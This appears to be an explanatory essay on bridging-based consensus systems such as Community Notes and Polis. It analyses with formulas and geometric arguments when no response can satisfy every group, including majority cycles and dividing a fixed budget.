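# When no response is acceptable to every group: the limits of consensus-seeking AI

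## How a system searches for a response every group accepts

Consensus-seeking AI is software that searches for a text that people on opposing sides of a dispute will all approve. The best-known case is Community Notes, a program on the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers, and lately language models, write short notes that add context to misleading posts. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube now run programs of the same kind. Researchers have proposed a similar test for chatbots that answer political questions, and peacebuilders have used such a test to draft joint statements during a war.

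All of these use bridging, which ranks responses by the approval they get from people who usually disagree. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), the Australian policy forum YourView did this first, in 2012. The consultation tool Polis and Twitter each developed the method independently. Twitter's program began in 2021 as Birdwatch. At first it published a note when 84% of raters marked it helpful, so a large enough faction could publish what it liked. On 28 February 2022 the company switched to a bridging algorithm, which settled the status of fewer notes (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026) because it required broader agreement. The algorithm's designers credit the phrase "bridging-based ranking" to a white paper from the same period (Wojcik,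 Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022).

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues for extending the idea to chatbots, because if people are going to get most of their political information from machines, someone has to define a neutral answer. Stray defines it as the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair inclusion of their view, with equal shares of each side approving. This requires much less than agreement, since someone can think an answer is fair to both sides and still think one side is wrong. More obvious definitions of neutrality fail, because a model that never changed anyone's opinion would have to hide good arguments, and one that stated only true facts could still mislead through its choice of facts.

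In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) then tried it with 7,434 Americans on 20 contested issues. On every issue, at least one AI response scored above 0.60 with both sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the search often succeeds on questions of value. The researchers deliberately left out purely factual disputes.

### The search loop

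A generator writes candidate responses. The system measures or predicts how much each group approves of each candidate, combines those approvals into a score, and publishes a response that scores high enough. If none does, the system stays silent or tries again.

X's own AI note writer is a large-scale working example. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that it produced 52% of the notes that reached the public in June 2026. When users flag a post, two language models each draft up to three notes. A small classifier trained on past ratings picks the better drafts, and further filters remove those unlikely to win approval. Human raters then vote on the remaining drafts, and their votes decide which are published. As ratings come in, the software deletes notes that look likely to fail, and it attempts a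 new draft one hour and three hours later if the earlier note has not yet passed.

In Collaborative Notes, a second X feature, raters send suggestions along with their ratings, and a language model rewrites the draft in response, as De, Slaughter and colleagues describe in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Scoring starts once a draft has five ratings, and a note's status locks after two weeks without change. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes also training the language models that write notes on these ratings, while people still decide what to publish.

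*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model trained to draft consensus statements from the opinions of a divided group's members, with the aim of gaining approval across the group. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine later developed this approach further.

Asking people is slow, so most systems predict at least some of the approval. Konya and colleagues ran a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which each participant voted on a sample of statements and software predicted the missing votes. A language model condensed the statements with the broadest predicted support into a short list, and the participants then voted on that list. Each final statement had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side. The participants already worked for peace, so this figure doesn't show how much support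 the statements would have among Israelis and Palestinians in general.

### Groups, acceptance sets and the default outcome

A group is a set of people whose approval the system counts separately, such as conservatives, or everyone who voted a certain way in a consultation. The approval threshold is the share of a group that must approve before the group counts as accepting. A group's acceptance set is then every response, written or not yet written, that would clear the threshold with that group. In symbols, if *a*(*y*, *g*) is the share of group *g* that approves response *y*, and *t* is the threshold, the acceptance set of *g* is

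A(*g*) = { *y* : *a*(*y*, *g*) ≥ *t* }

A mutually acceptable response is one that lies in every group's acceptance set. Such a response exists only if the sets share at least one member:

A(1) ∩ A(2) ∩ … ∩ A(*n*) ≠ ∅

Everything else about the search, including how clever the generator is and how many drafts it tries, matters only if this condition holds.

Whether a response counts as acceptable to every group depends on where the designers set the threshold. Stray and colleagues averaged five-point ratings instead of counting approvers, but the threshold matters in the same way. At a threshold of 0.60, all 20 of their issues had a response that both sides accepted. At 0.70, hate speech and school vouchers still had one, but approval from both sides was harder to get on other issues, including abortion and health care.

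Whether a response is acceptable also depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if no response is issued. For Community Notes, the default is that a misleading post appears without a note. *Acceptable* in this sense means better than the default, so an acceptable response may be far from what anyone would have chosen. *United for Change* (2020) presents a mathematical model of deliberation in which a person accepts a proposal if they prefer it to the status quo.

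*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) gives a toy example with three people, A, B and C, who like a text less the farther they are from it. B is 6 away from the status quo and C is 8 away. A software mediator proposes a text at distance 1 from each of them, and both accept. The process stops there because two out of three is a majority. A would also have accepted, since A is 9 from the status quo and, as the other distances imply, only 4 from the compromise. If the status quo had been 3 away from A, A would have refused the same text.

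### Three ways to score a candidate

Suppose a system counts three groups, of 60, 30 and 10 people, and has three candidates.

| Candidate | Group of 60 | Group of 30 | Group of 10 | Everyone | Lowest group rate | Polis product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 90% | 30% | 87% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| R | 95% | 90% | 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Twitter's old 84% rule would have published P, which seven of the ten people in the smallest group reject.

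The simplest bridging score is the lowest approval rate in any group:

score(*y*) = min over groups of *a*(*y*, *g*)

Q wins under this rule. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used the rule to select statements for a draft policy, and likens it to the egalitarian principle of judging an arrangement by how the worst-off fare, with groups in place of individuals. The rule is convenient because its score can be checked directly against the condition above. If the lowest rate reaches the threshold, every group accepts. But one bad estimate for one small group can make a good candidate lose. Konya and colleagues worried about this when they divided participants by age, gender and religiosity at once, so they made a second list using the Community Notes formula and kept the statements from both.

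Polis, which sorts participants into groups by how they vote, multiplies the groups' approval rates together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the recipe, which includes a small correction for thin data:

score(*y*) = product over groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

For R this is 58/62 × 28/32 × 7/12, or about 0.48. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes yet a term of one half and avoid division by zero. If all ten members of the smallest group voted against R, their term would fall to 1/12 and the score to about 0.07, so a small united group can still block a comment. Short of that, strong approval in one group makes up for weaker approval in another, which is why R scores higher than Q. The score also shrinks as groups are added. Approval of 70% in every group gives roughly 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so the score is useful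 for ranking comments within one conversation, but no fixed cutoff can represent "every group accepts" across conversations.

Community Notes does without separate groups. It places raters and notes along a single axis of disagreement, a line along which people's judgments differ, and works out the positions from the ratings alone. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the model predicts it as

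rating = μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

The global mean μ measures how generous raters are overall, and the rater intercept *i*(rater) measures how lenient the individual rater is. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on the axis. Their product is positive and raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side, and is negative and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the choice of which end is positive is arbitrary. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) finds that the axis closely follows the political left and right in the United States.

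The remaining term, the note intercept *i*(note), is the helpfulness that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. Whether a note is published depends mainly on this term. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues described, the system publishes notes with an intercept of at least 0.40, classes those at −0.08 or below as not helpful, and labels the rest "needs more ratings". Most proposed notes keep that label.

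The bridging comes from how the software fits the formula. It minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, and Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on intercepts (0.15) five times the penalty on factors (0.03). The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before it raises the note's intercept.

In a simplified case, μ is 0.5 and all raters have average leniency, with half at +1 on the axis and half at −1. If everyone rates a note helpful, the ratings don't depend on viewpoint and the intercept is near 0.5, so the note passes. If the +1 raters rate it helpful and the −1 raters rate it not helpful, an intercept of 0 and a note factor of 0.5 reproduce the ratings exactly, so the note fails.

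Now suppose only the +1 raters have voted, all of them for helpful. Any intercept and factor that add up to 0.5 would fit these votes. The penalties determine the split, which is about 0.08 for the intercept and 0.42 for the factor. That intercept is too low for the note to pass, and more votes from +1 raters will not change the result.

An intercept of 0.40 does not represent a share of people, so it is not an approval threshold. Finding out whether it tracks approval on both sides requires a survey, and Wojcik and colleagues ran one among Twitter users. Notes chosen by the bridging algorithm scored higher on helpfulness than notes chosen by baseline selection rules, by about three percentage points with Democrats and about ten with Republicans.

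### When nothing passes

A user who sees a post without a note, or a chatbot that declines to answer, can't tell why. There are three possible reasons, and they need different remedies.

The system may have tried only a few drafts, none of which passed. This can happen without any real disagreement. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes marked "needs more ratings" had fewer than ten ratings, and ten is in effect the minimum for publication. The formula also holds such notes back. Goyal and colleagues show that a note's intercept is roughly the sum of what remains of its ratings after removing the effects of leniency and viewpoint, divided by the number of ratings plus a constant. A handful of enthusiastic ratings therefore still produces a low intercept. More raters or more drafts might fix this.

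A search may also fail because the generator can't produce a response that would pass, although one exists. Language models tend to give the same few kinds of answer. In the study by Stray and colleagues, GPT's default responses averaged 0.72 with the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 with the more conservative side. When the researchers told the same model to write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the tradeoffs, it averaged 0.69 and 0.68. If the threshold were 0.65, a search limited to default responses would typically have failed with the more conservative side because of the prompt.

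Finally, the groups' acceptance sets may have no response in common, so that no possible response would pass. The other two failures would then follow, but neither is enough evidence that this one has occurred. The tested candidates are a small part of what the generator could write, which is itself a small part of what anyone could write. Stray suggests that on a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best available answer might win only 20% approval from each side. That figure is a guess, and sampling more answers could show that it is too low but could not confirm it. Showing that no better answer exists requires an argument that covers every possible wording.

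## Disagreement spread over several independent axes

In one geometric argument, every possible response has a position, and each group accepts the responses close enough to its own view. The number of axes of disagreement then affects how easily the groups' sets of acceptable responses overlap.

On a single axis, each acceptance set is an interval. Suppose three groups are judging how strict a rule should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and they accept 1 to 5, 4 to 8 and 3 to 9. Every two of these intervals overlap, and all three include the range from 4 to 5. Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008) prove in *Voting in Agreeable Societies* that whenever every two intervals overlap, all of them share at least one point. The highest lower end (here 4) cannot be above the lowest upper end (here 5), because then the two groups they belong to would have no overlap. Everything from the first point to the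 second is therefore acceptable to every group, however many groups there are. The same holds when the only options are a short list of drafts, as long as every two groups accept some draft in common.

### Three groups that can agree only in pairs

With two axes, a shared acceptable response for every two groups no longer guarantees one for all of them. If three groups sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and each accepts every response within a distance *r* of its corner, then each group's acceptable responses form a disc. Two discs first touch at *r* = 1, at the midpoint of the side between them. At *r* = 1.1, each pair of discs overlaps in a small area around that midpoint, but the three overlaps have no point in common. All three discs first meet at the centre of the triangle, which is 2/√3, or about 1.155, from each corner. When *r* is at least 1 but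 less than 2/√3, every two groups share an acceptable response, but no response is acceptable to all three.

The proof covers every position at once. For any response *y*, the squared distances to the corners A, B and C satisfy

|*y* − A|² + |*y* − B|² + |*y* − C|² = 4 + 3 × |*y* − centre|²

so they add up to at least 4. If all three distances were 1.1 or less, they would add up to at most 3.63.

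Helly's theorem, proved in 1913, covers the general case. It applies to convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (Abrahams, Lippincott and Zell, 2009) describes convexity as a way of requiring voters to be reasonable, because any compromise between two positions a voter accepts is also acceptable to that voter. With *d* axes, if every *d* + 1 of the sets share a point, they all do. One therefore has to check the groups three at a time on two axes, and four at a time on three axes.

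The theorem also implies that if ten groups divided along two axes have no mutually acceptable response, then some three of them have none. Identifying those three is enough to show that no response will be acceptable to all ten.

Groups at this type of impasse can also be close to agreement. If all groups are equally tolerant and every pair can agree, widening each group's disc of acceptable responses by 15.5% always produces a shared response on two axes, and widening it by 41.5% is enough on any number of axes. A slightly worse default outcome might be enough to end the impasse, because it makes every group a little less choosy.

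### When groups judge each axis separately

With any number of axes, pairwise agreement does guarantee a response acceptable to every group if each group sets an acceptable range on each axis and accepts any response that falls within all of its ranges. Each group's acceptance set is then a rectangle, or a box if there are more than two axes. If every two boxes overlap, every two ranges overlap on each axis, so by the one-axis argument all the groups share an acceptable value there. A response that combines these shared values lies in every box.

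In the triangle example, if the corners are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1.73) and each group tolerates a gap of up to 1.1 on each axis, the response at (1, 0.8) satisfies all three groups. It is 1 away from the first group on one axis and 0.8 on the other, both within the limit. If each group instead accepted only responses within a disc of radius 1.1, the first group would refuse this one, because the two gaps combine to a distance of 1.28. The outcome therefore depends on whether people judge the gaps separately or together. People who judge them together may also accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another, as in bargaining over a fixed amount.

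Researchers have not settled which of these is more realistic. Humphreys and Laver (2009), in *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, report that when the axes are easy to tell apart, psychologists often find that people add up the differences on each axis, which gives the city-block distance. The few political studies they found tend to support this too. On two axes, a city-block acceptance set is a square standing on its corner, so if all the groups give the axes the same relative weight, agreement between every pair still guarantees that all of them can agree. This guarantee fails on three axes. For example, groups at (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) can agree in pairs and even in threes at a tolerance of 1, but all four can agree only if the tolerance is at least 1.5.

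Even with boxes, settling each axis by a separate vote is a mistake when not everyone can be satisfied. *Approval Voting in Product Societies* (Mazur, Sondjaja and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of five people choosing the start time and length of a meeting. A majority accepts a later start and a different majority accepts a shorter meeting, but only one person accepts a meeting that is both later and shorter, while other combinations suit two people.

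The guarantee for boxes also covers all positions, not just the drafts a system has tested. With three groups, each pair may accept a different draft, and none of those three drafts may be acceptable to all the groups, even though a fourth draft would satisfy all of them. If the system has asked about each axis separately, it can work out where that fourth draft should lie.

### Where text departs from the geometry

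*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* uses language models to place texts in a space where distance represents difference in meaning, and calls finding good compromise proposals an open question. One difficulty is that the midpoint between two statements may not correspond to any statement. A 25% tax is halfway between a 20% tax and a 30% tax, but any sentence halfway between saying that a court has jurisdiction and saying that it doesn't may be too vague to be useful. Helly's theorem can therefore guarantee a point in the space that is acceptable to every group, even when nobody can write a response that corresponds to it.

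Acceptance sets may also have gaps. Someone might accept a full ban or no ban but reject a partial ban as unworkable. *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (Su and Zerbib, 2017) surveys results on one axis when each person's acceptance set can be two separate intervals. If every two people accept some response in common, the theorems guarantee a response that at least a third of the whole group accepts, whereas with unbroken intervals there would be one that everybody accepts.

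A single response can also present two positions and attribute each to the people who hold it, whereas a point on an axis represents only one position. Stray and colleagues did this by prompting a model to write a paragraph for each side. Groups whose preferred policies have nothing in common may still accept the same description of the dispute. The geometry is therefore conclusive only for the parts of a response that must take a definite position, such as an amount or a date, and only if the researcher has specified the acceptance sets correctly. Elsewhere, it helps explain how impasses arise.

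### What partial agreement guarantees

Complete pairwise agreement is rare in a large population, so Berg and colleagues also studied a weaker condition. A society is (*k*, *m*)-agreeable if, among every *m* people, some *k* accept the same response. When responses lie on one axis, at least (*k* − 1)/(*m* − 1) of the people in such a society accept the same response.

In their example, a street has fourteen restaurants, and each resident eats only at the five nearest, which form an interval along the street. Any three residents make fifteen choices between them, so at least two must have a restaurant in common. The society is therefore (2, 3)-agreeable, which means some restaurant serves at least half the residents. If two residents' intervals don't overlap, everyone accepts at least one of two restaurants, the highest lower end and the lowest upper end of all the intervals, so one of the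 two must be acceptable to at least half.

With *d* axes and convex acceptance sets, the share that Berg and colleagues can guarantee is

1 − (1 − C(*k*, *d* + 1) / C(*m*, *d* + 1))^(1/(*d* + 1))

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This is much less, as the table shows.

| Who can agree | One axis | Two axes, judged separately | Two axes, any convex sets |
|---|---|---|---|
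| Every two people | Everyone | Everyone | No fixed share |
| Two of every three | 50% | 25% | No fixed share |
| Three of every four | All but one person | All but one person | 9% |
| Nine of every ten | All but one person | All but one person | 33% |
| Every three people | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |

These figures are proven minimums, and some of the true minimums are probably higher. When two of every three people can agree on a response and each axis is judged separately, Abrahams and colleagues prove a minimum of 25%, but the worst case they describe has 37.5%. For the case with a proven minimum of 9%, Su and Zerbib conjecture that the true minimum is a third.

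Agreement between every two people does not guarantee that any fixed share of the population will accept the same response. If a hundred people's acceptance sets are long straight lines across a plane, with no two parallel and no three crossing at the same point, every two people can agree, but no response has more than two supporters. Such extreme shapes are unlikely in practice. Su and Zerbib report that if the sets are discs of any size and every two overlap, four responses are enough to give everyone one they accept. At least one of the four is therefore acceptable to at least a quarter of the population.

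A system that tests drafts on pairs of people, or reports how often two people from different groups agree, may therefore greatly overestimate the chance that the whole population will accept a draft.

### Why majority rule does not rescue the search

If no response satisfies everyone, a designer might choose the candidate that wins a majority vote against each of the others. This works on one axis when people prefer positions closer to their own, because the middle person's position then beats any alternative. With more axes there is usually no such winner, as the triangle example shows with three drafts, each on a different side.

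| Draft | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| Y | 1.74 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Z | 1.20 | 1.74 | 0.80 |

B and C prefer Y to X, A and C prefer Z to Y, and A and B prefer X to Z, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Choosing the centre of the triangle doesn't end the cycle, because any two groups would prefer the midpoint between them.

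Charles Plott worked out in 1967 the special conditions needed for a winner to exist. Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, restate the condition for an odd number of people who each prefer whichever position is closer to their own. A median line has at least half the people on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other. A position can survive every majority challenge only if all the median lines pass through it. The three sides of the triangle are median lines and don't meet at one point, so no position survives. When the median lines do all meet, a tiny change in someone's views normally separates them. With an even number of people and two axes, a stable winner can exist without this coincidence, but the chance falls quickly as the number of people grows.

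McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that the cycles generally run through almost the entire space. A series of majority votes can lead from nearly any starting point to nearly any other, including positions that everyone likes less than some available alternative. The proof concerns carefully chosen sequences, and ordinary ones may stay much closer to the middle. But if software compares drafts two at a time and keeps the winner, the order of comparison can determine which draft it publishes.

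City-block preferences help a little here too. Humphreys and Laver show that, when an odd number of people have such preferences and weight the axes alike, two axes always have a stable winner, which takes the median position on each. In their simulations with 15 people and randomly scattered views, though, a stable winner existed 25% of the time on three axes and 1% of the time on four.

The other remedy is to require more than a bare majority to replace a response. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found that with *d* axes, some response is certain to survive every challenge only if the quota is above *d*/(*d* + 1) of the people. The quota must exceed one-half for one axis, two-thirds for two and three-quarters for three. For a finite list of *T* drafts, it must exceed (*T* − 1)/*T*, which is 90% for ten drafts.

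When people prefer responses closer to their own positions, the fact that such a quota is enough follows from Helly's theorem. With two axes and a quota above two-thirds, every coalition large enough to replace a response leaves out less than a third of the people, so any three such coalitions share a member. A response survives a coalition's challenge if it lies in the area spanned by the members' positions, because then no alternative is closer to all of them. Any three of these areas contain the shared member's position, so by Helly's theorem all the areas have a point in common. A response at that point survives every challenge.

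This protects an existing response from being replaced but doesn't make it acceptable. In the triangle, the quota has to be all three groups. Draft X then survives because A will always object to Y, but C, at a distance of 1.74, may still think X is worse than no response.

### A second axis in Community Notes

The Community Notes formula assumes that people's disagreements fit on one axis. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), X uses a single axis to avoid fitting noise and expects to add more as its data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested the assumption by refitting the program's base model with two position numbers for each rater and note instead of one. Their data, from X's public release of June 2026, were 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million raters gave to 2.33 million notes.

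An extra axis always improves the fit to ratings the model has already seen, so the researchers tested the model on 2% of the ratings, which they had held back. The typical prediction error, on the 0-to-1 rating scale, was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second axis reduced the error about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly reduced it at all. They ran this comparison on a smaller release from July because X had withdrawn the June data, but an earlier run on the June ratings had shown a similar improvement from the second axis.

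They also reshuffled the ratings at random and refitted the model. The two axes still split the variation in note positions about equally, but predictions on unseen ratings did not improve. If the researchers had relied on the share of variation, as is common, they could have mistaken noise for a second axis.

The researchers also tested whether the second axis only reflects topic. They removed all notes they had classed as about COVID or Ukraine, estimated raters' positions from the other topics, and used those positions to predict ratings on the removed notes. The second position reduced the error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first did. People therefore carry a second viewpoint from topic to topic. The test doesn't show that this viewpoint is the second axis found in the full data, because it matched both original axes weakly and about equally.

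Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had interpreted the single axis as left versus right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis the same way and the second as trust in institutions. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie farthest out on the second axis, while notes about immigration divide raters sharply on the first and barely on the second. The trust interpretation is plausible but tentative, because nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions. Part of the second axis may reflect region or language. Active raters form two camps on the first axis but are spread continuously along the second.

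Notes far from the middle of the second axis are much less likely to be shown to the public. The researchers took the fifth of notes that least divided raters politically, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by their distance from the middle of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle and 11.7% of those farthest from it. The minimum of 100 ratings matters because notes farther out get fewer ratings. Without it, the share published falls from 45.8% to 2.7%.

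The researchers say that X would not publish these notes even if its formula had a second axis. Publication depends mainly on the note intercept, which is low for these notes whether the model is fitted with one axis or two. From the middle of the second axis to its far end, the average intercept falls from 0.79 to 0.58 with one axis and from 0.80 to 0.56 with two. These values are on a different scale from X's threshold of 0.40. Some of the notes may be less helpful.

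A variation on the earlier simplified case shows why the extra axis doesn't help a note pass. Suppose half the raters on each political side trust institutions and rate a note helpful, while the other half don't and rate it not helpful. Left and right give it the same average, 0.5, so a one-axis fit assigns it a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0, as it would a mediocre note that divides nobody. A two-axis fit captures the split over trust and reproduces every rating with a second factor of 0.5, but the intercept is still 0, so the note fails under both fits.

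Omitting an axis could even cause a note to pass when raters disagree along that axis. If 95% of raters trusted institutions and only they rated the note helpful, the average rating would be 0.95. A one-axis intercept could then reach about 0.45, while a two-axis fit could attribute the split to viewpoint and keep the intercept near 0. The two sets of intercepts match closely, which suggests that this effect is small on average, though it might be large for particular notes.

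### Agreement on both axes or on either

Andreou and Sirivianos leave open how a rule should treat the second axis. They note that requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it across either one would be more permissive.

The permissive "either" rule is hard to defend when each political side is evenly split, as in the simplified case. Left and right rate that note alike, but half of each side rejects it, so it is in neither side's acceptance set at any threshold above 50%. If the rule required only similar ratings, it would count equal division as approval. It would also admit notes that split left from right, as long as trusting and distrusting raters judged them alike. Bridging was meant to stop such notes, and X now publishes only 0.45% of those with at least 50 ratings. Each added axis would weaken the rule further, because almost any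 note will get similar ratings from both sides of some axis.

The case is harder when distrustful raters are a minority on both political sides. Suppose they are a quarter of each side and all reject a note about vaccines that everyone else finds helpful. The note then has 75% approval on each side. Requiring agreement on both axes gives the distrustful quarter a veto, and requiring it on either one lets the note through. The veto can be defended because these may be the readers it matters most to reach, and because bridging exists to stop a large majority from publishing whatever it likes. But the best evidence about a vaccine often comes from the institutions they distrust, so a well-sourced note might never pass.

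Whether a second required axis would help depends on why distrustful raters reject the note. If the wording is condescending or the sources are selective, the axis would catch a real fault that a rewrite could fix. If these raters would reject any note that cites a health agency, no rewrite that keeps the source will help, and their rejection is poor evidence about that note. The refit can't separate these explanations, because Andreou and Sirivianos did not test wording or tone. Showing distrustful raters the same correction with different sources and phrasing would help distinguish the two explanations.

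## Conflicts over dividing a fixed amount

The geometric argument is most reliable when a response has to specify amounts. The simplest such case is dividing a fixed total, such as a budget shared by two regions. A conflict is constant-sum if the groups' shares add up to the same total whatever the outcome, so one group can get more only if another gets less. Such conflicts are more commonly called zero-sum because the gains and losses relative to any starting division add up to zero.

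Suppose each group *i* has a minimum demand *m*(*i*), the smallest share it would accept, and the total is *T*. A division acceptable to every group exists only if

*m*(1) + *m*(2) + … + *m*(*n*) ≤ *T*

The system can satisfy every group only if their minimum demands add up to no more than the total. It can then give each group its minimum and distribute the rest in any way. If two groups demand at least 60 and 55 out of 100, their demands exceed the total by 15, and no wording of the response can satisfy both while they keep to those demands.

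Groups' demands can be compatible in every pair but impossible to meet all at once, so the only sure check is to add them all up. If three groups each demand 40 out of 100, any two can have what they want, but all three need 120. Helly's theorem gives no shortcut here. Dividing a total among *n* groups is a problem with *n* − 1 dimensions, because the last share is whatever remains, and in *n* − 1 dimensions the theorem requires checking the demands *n* at a time, which means all of them.

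A group's demands depend partly on what happens if there is no agreement. If the budget lapses and everyone gets nothing, almost any division leaves both groups better off. If last year's 60–40 division continues instead, the whole budget is already divided, and one group can gain only if the other loses. So if both groups insist on at least what they have now, only the existing division is acceptable to both.

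If two groups demand at least 60 and 55 out of 100, those demands can't both match what the groups would get without an agreement, because that outcome can't total more than 100 either. At least one group must be overestimating what it would get without one (in a court case, for example), overstating its minimum, or holding out for what it considers fair. Better information might lower an optimistic demand, but probably not one based on fairness.

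*Claiming a large slice of a small pie* reports three studies in which negotiators consistently underestimated the bargaining zone, the range of deals that both sides would accept. If each group privately and honestly told an AI system the least it would accept, the system could detect when the amount available was enough to meet every group's minimum.

### Why a majority can overturn any division

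Economists study conflicts over dividing a fixed amount as the divide-the-dollar problem. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton describe it in *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* as a choice among all the ways to split a budget, by voters who each care only about their own share. With three or more voters, there is always another division that a majority prefers. Taking the whole share of any voter who has one and spreading it among the others makes all the others better off, and they form a majority.

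From 34–33–33, B and C would vote for 0–50–50. A and B would then prefer 40–60–0, and A and C would prefer 50–0–50 to that. This is a stark example of the majority cycles described in the previous section. Dutta and colleagues cite results showing that the uncovered set, a standard way of narrowing down where majority voting might end, does not rule out any division here.

The outcome can then depend on who makes the proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) models an agenda setter who proposes divisions of a dollar over several rounds and can end up with all of it in three. In a simplified version, three voters each start with a third and accept anything that leaves them no worse off. The setter first takes one voter's share, leaving the other two unchanged. That voter now has nothing to lose, so the setter needs only one more vote and can take a second voter's share.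 Two voters, a majority, now have nothing, so the setter can take the last third. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the setter never gets everything if all the voters start with something.

Requiring every group's approval stops the cycle but doesn't determine the division. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) studies countries that share the gains from an agreement, and looks for divisions that no coalition could improve on for its own members by reaching the agreement without the other countries. Such divisions exist only if some countries are indispensable to the agreement, and they give those countries all the gains. If a system needs every group's approval, every group is indispensable, so every division of the gains passes this test. Something else, such as the bargaining procedure, has to decide among them. In the paper's model, a randomly drawn country proposes a deal each round,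 and the indispensable countries receive equal shares in the equilibria the paper examines.

### Agreeing on a sentence but not on the shares

Two groups that demand 60 and 55 from the same budget might both approve the sentence "each group should get a fair share", because each thinks its own demand is fair. The sentence is a mutually acceptable response, but it doesn't determine how to divide the budget. A system would be wrong to report it as a consensus on the division. The same applies to other vague statements that every group approves.

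More specific principles may only move the dispute. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a university that divides its budget by criteria, such as student numbers and research output, and has to decide how much weight each criterion gets. Suppose department A has 70% of the students and 40% of the research, and department B has the rest. If student numbers get weight *w* and research gets the remainder, A's percentage of the budget is

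70*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 30*w*

A demands 60, so it needs *w* to be at least 2/3. B demands 55, which leaves A at most 45, so B needs *w* to be at most 1/6. Both may sincerely approve of counting students and research, but no value of *w* gives both the money they demand.

Discussing principles can still help if it changes what the groups demand. If B comes to believe that student numbers are the right basis, it might accept 40 instead of insisting on 55, and the demands would then fit within the total.

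### Linking two disputes

Two fixed amounts can be easier to divide than one. Suppose groups A and B are dividing two pies of 100 units each. A values each unit of the first pie at 3 and each unit of the second at 1, and B's values are the reverse. The two pies together are worth 400 to each group, and each demands 60% of that, or 240. The groups could not both get 60% of a single pie, but here they can both get more than they demand, because giving A the first pie and B the second is worth 300 to each.

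| Division | Value to A | Value to B | Share of each group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pie split evenly | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Each gets 70 of its preferred pie and 30 of the other | 240 | 240 | 60% |
| Each gets all of its preferred pie | 300 | 300 | 75% |

Splitting each pie evenly doesn't meet the groups' demands. A swap does, and a partial swap is just enough. If the groups had demanded 60% of each pie separately, neither dispute could have been settled.

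This works only because the groups value the pies differently. If both valued the first pie three times as much as the second, their shares of the total value would always add up to 100%, so two demands for 60% could never both be met. Even with opposite priorities, two demands for 80% can't both be met, because they would need a combined value of 640, and giving every unit to whichever group values it more produces only 600.

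A system also needs information about how much each group cares. *Simple Majority Voting* notes that voting gives equal weight to someone passionately opposed to a measure and someone mildly in favour, though both could be better off if the opponent could offer the supporter something in exchange. A bridging system that records only approval of separate statements cannot find such exchanges.

The disputes must also be open at the same time. In a laboratory experiment on bargaining over several issues, good agreements depended critically on bargainers being able to make deals on bundles of issues (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2024, *Beyond Dividing the Pie*).

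In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) suggests a way to discover priorities that people are reluctant to reveal. A negotiator makes three quite different offers that are equally good for their own side, and learns the other side's priorities from which offers it dislikes most. Software could do much the same by showing each group several packages. Packages may also help when trust is low. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) investigated this possibility in three studies in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*.

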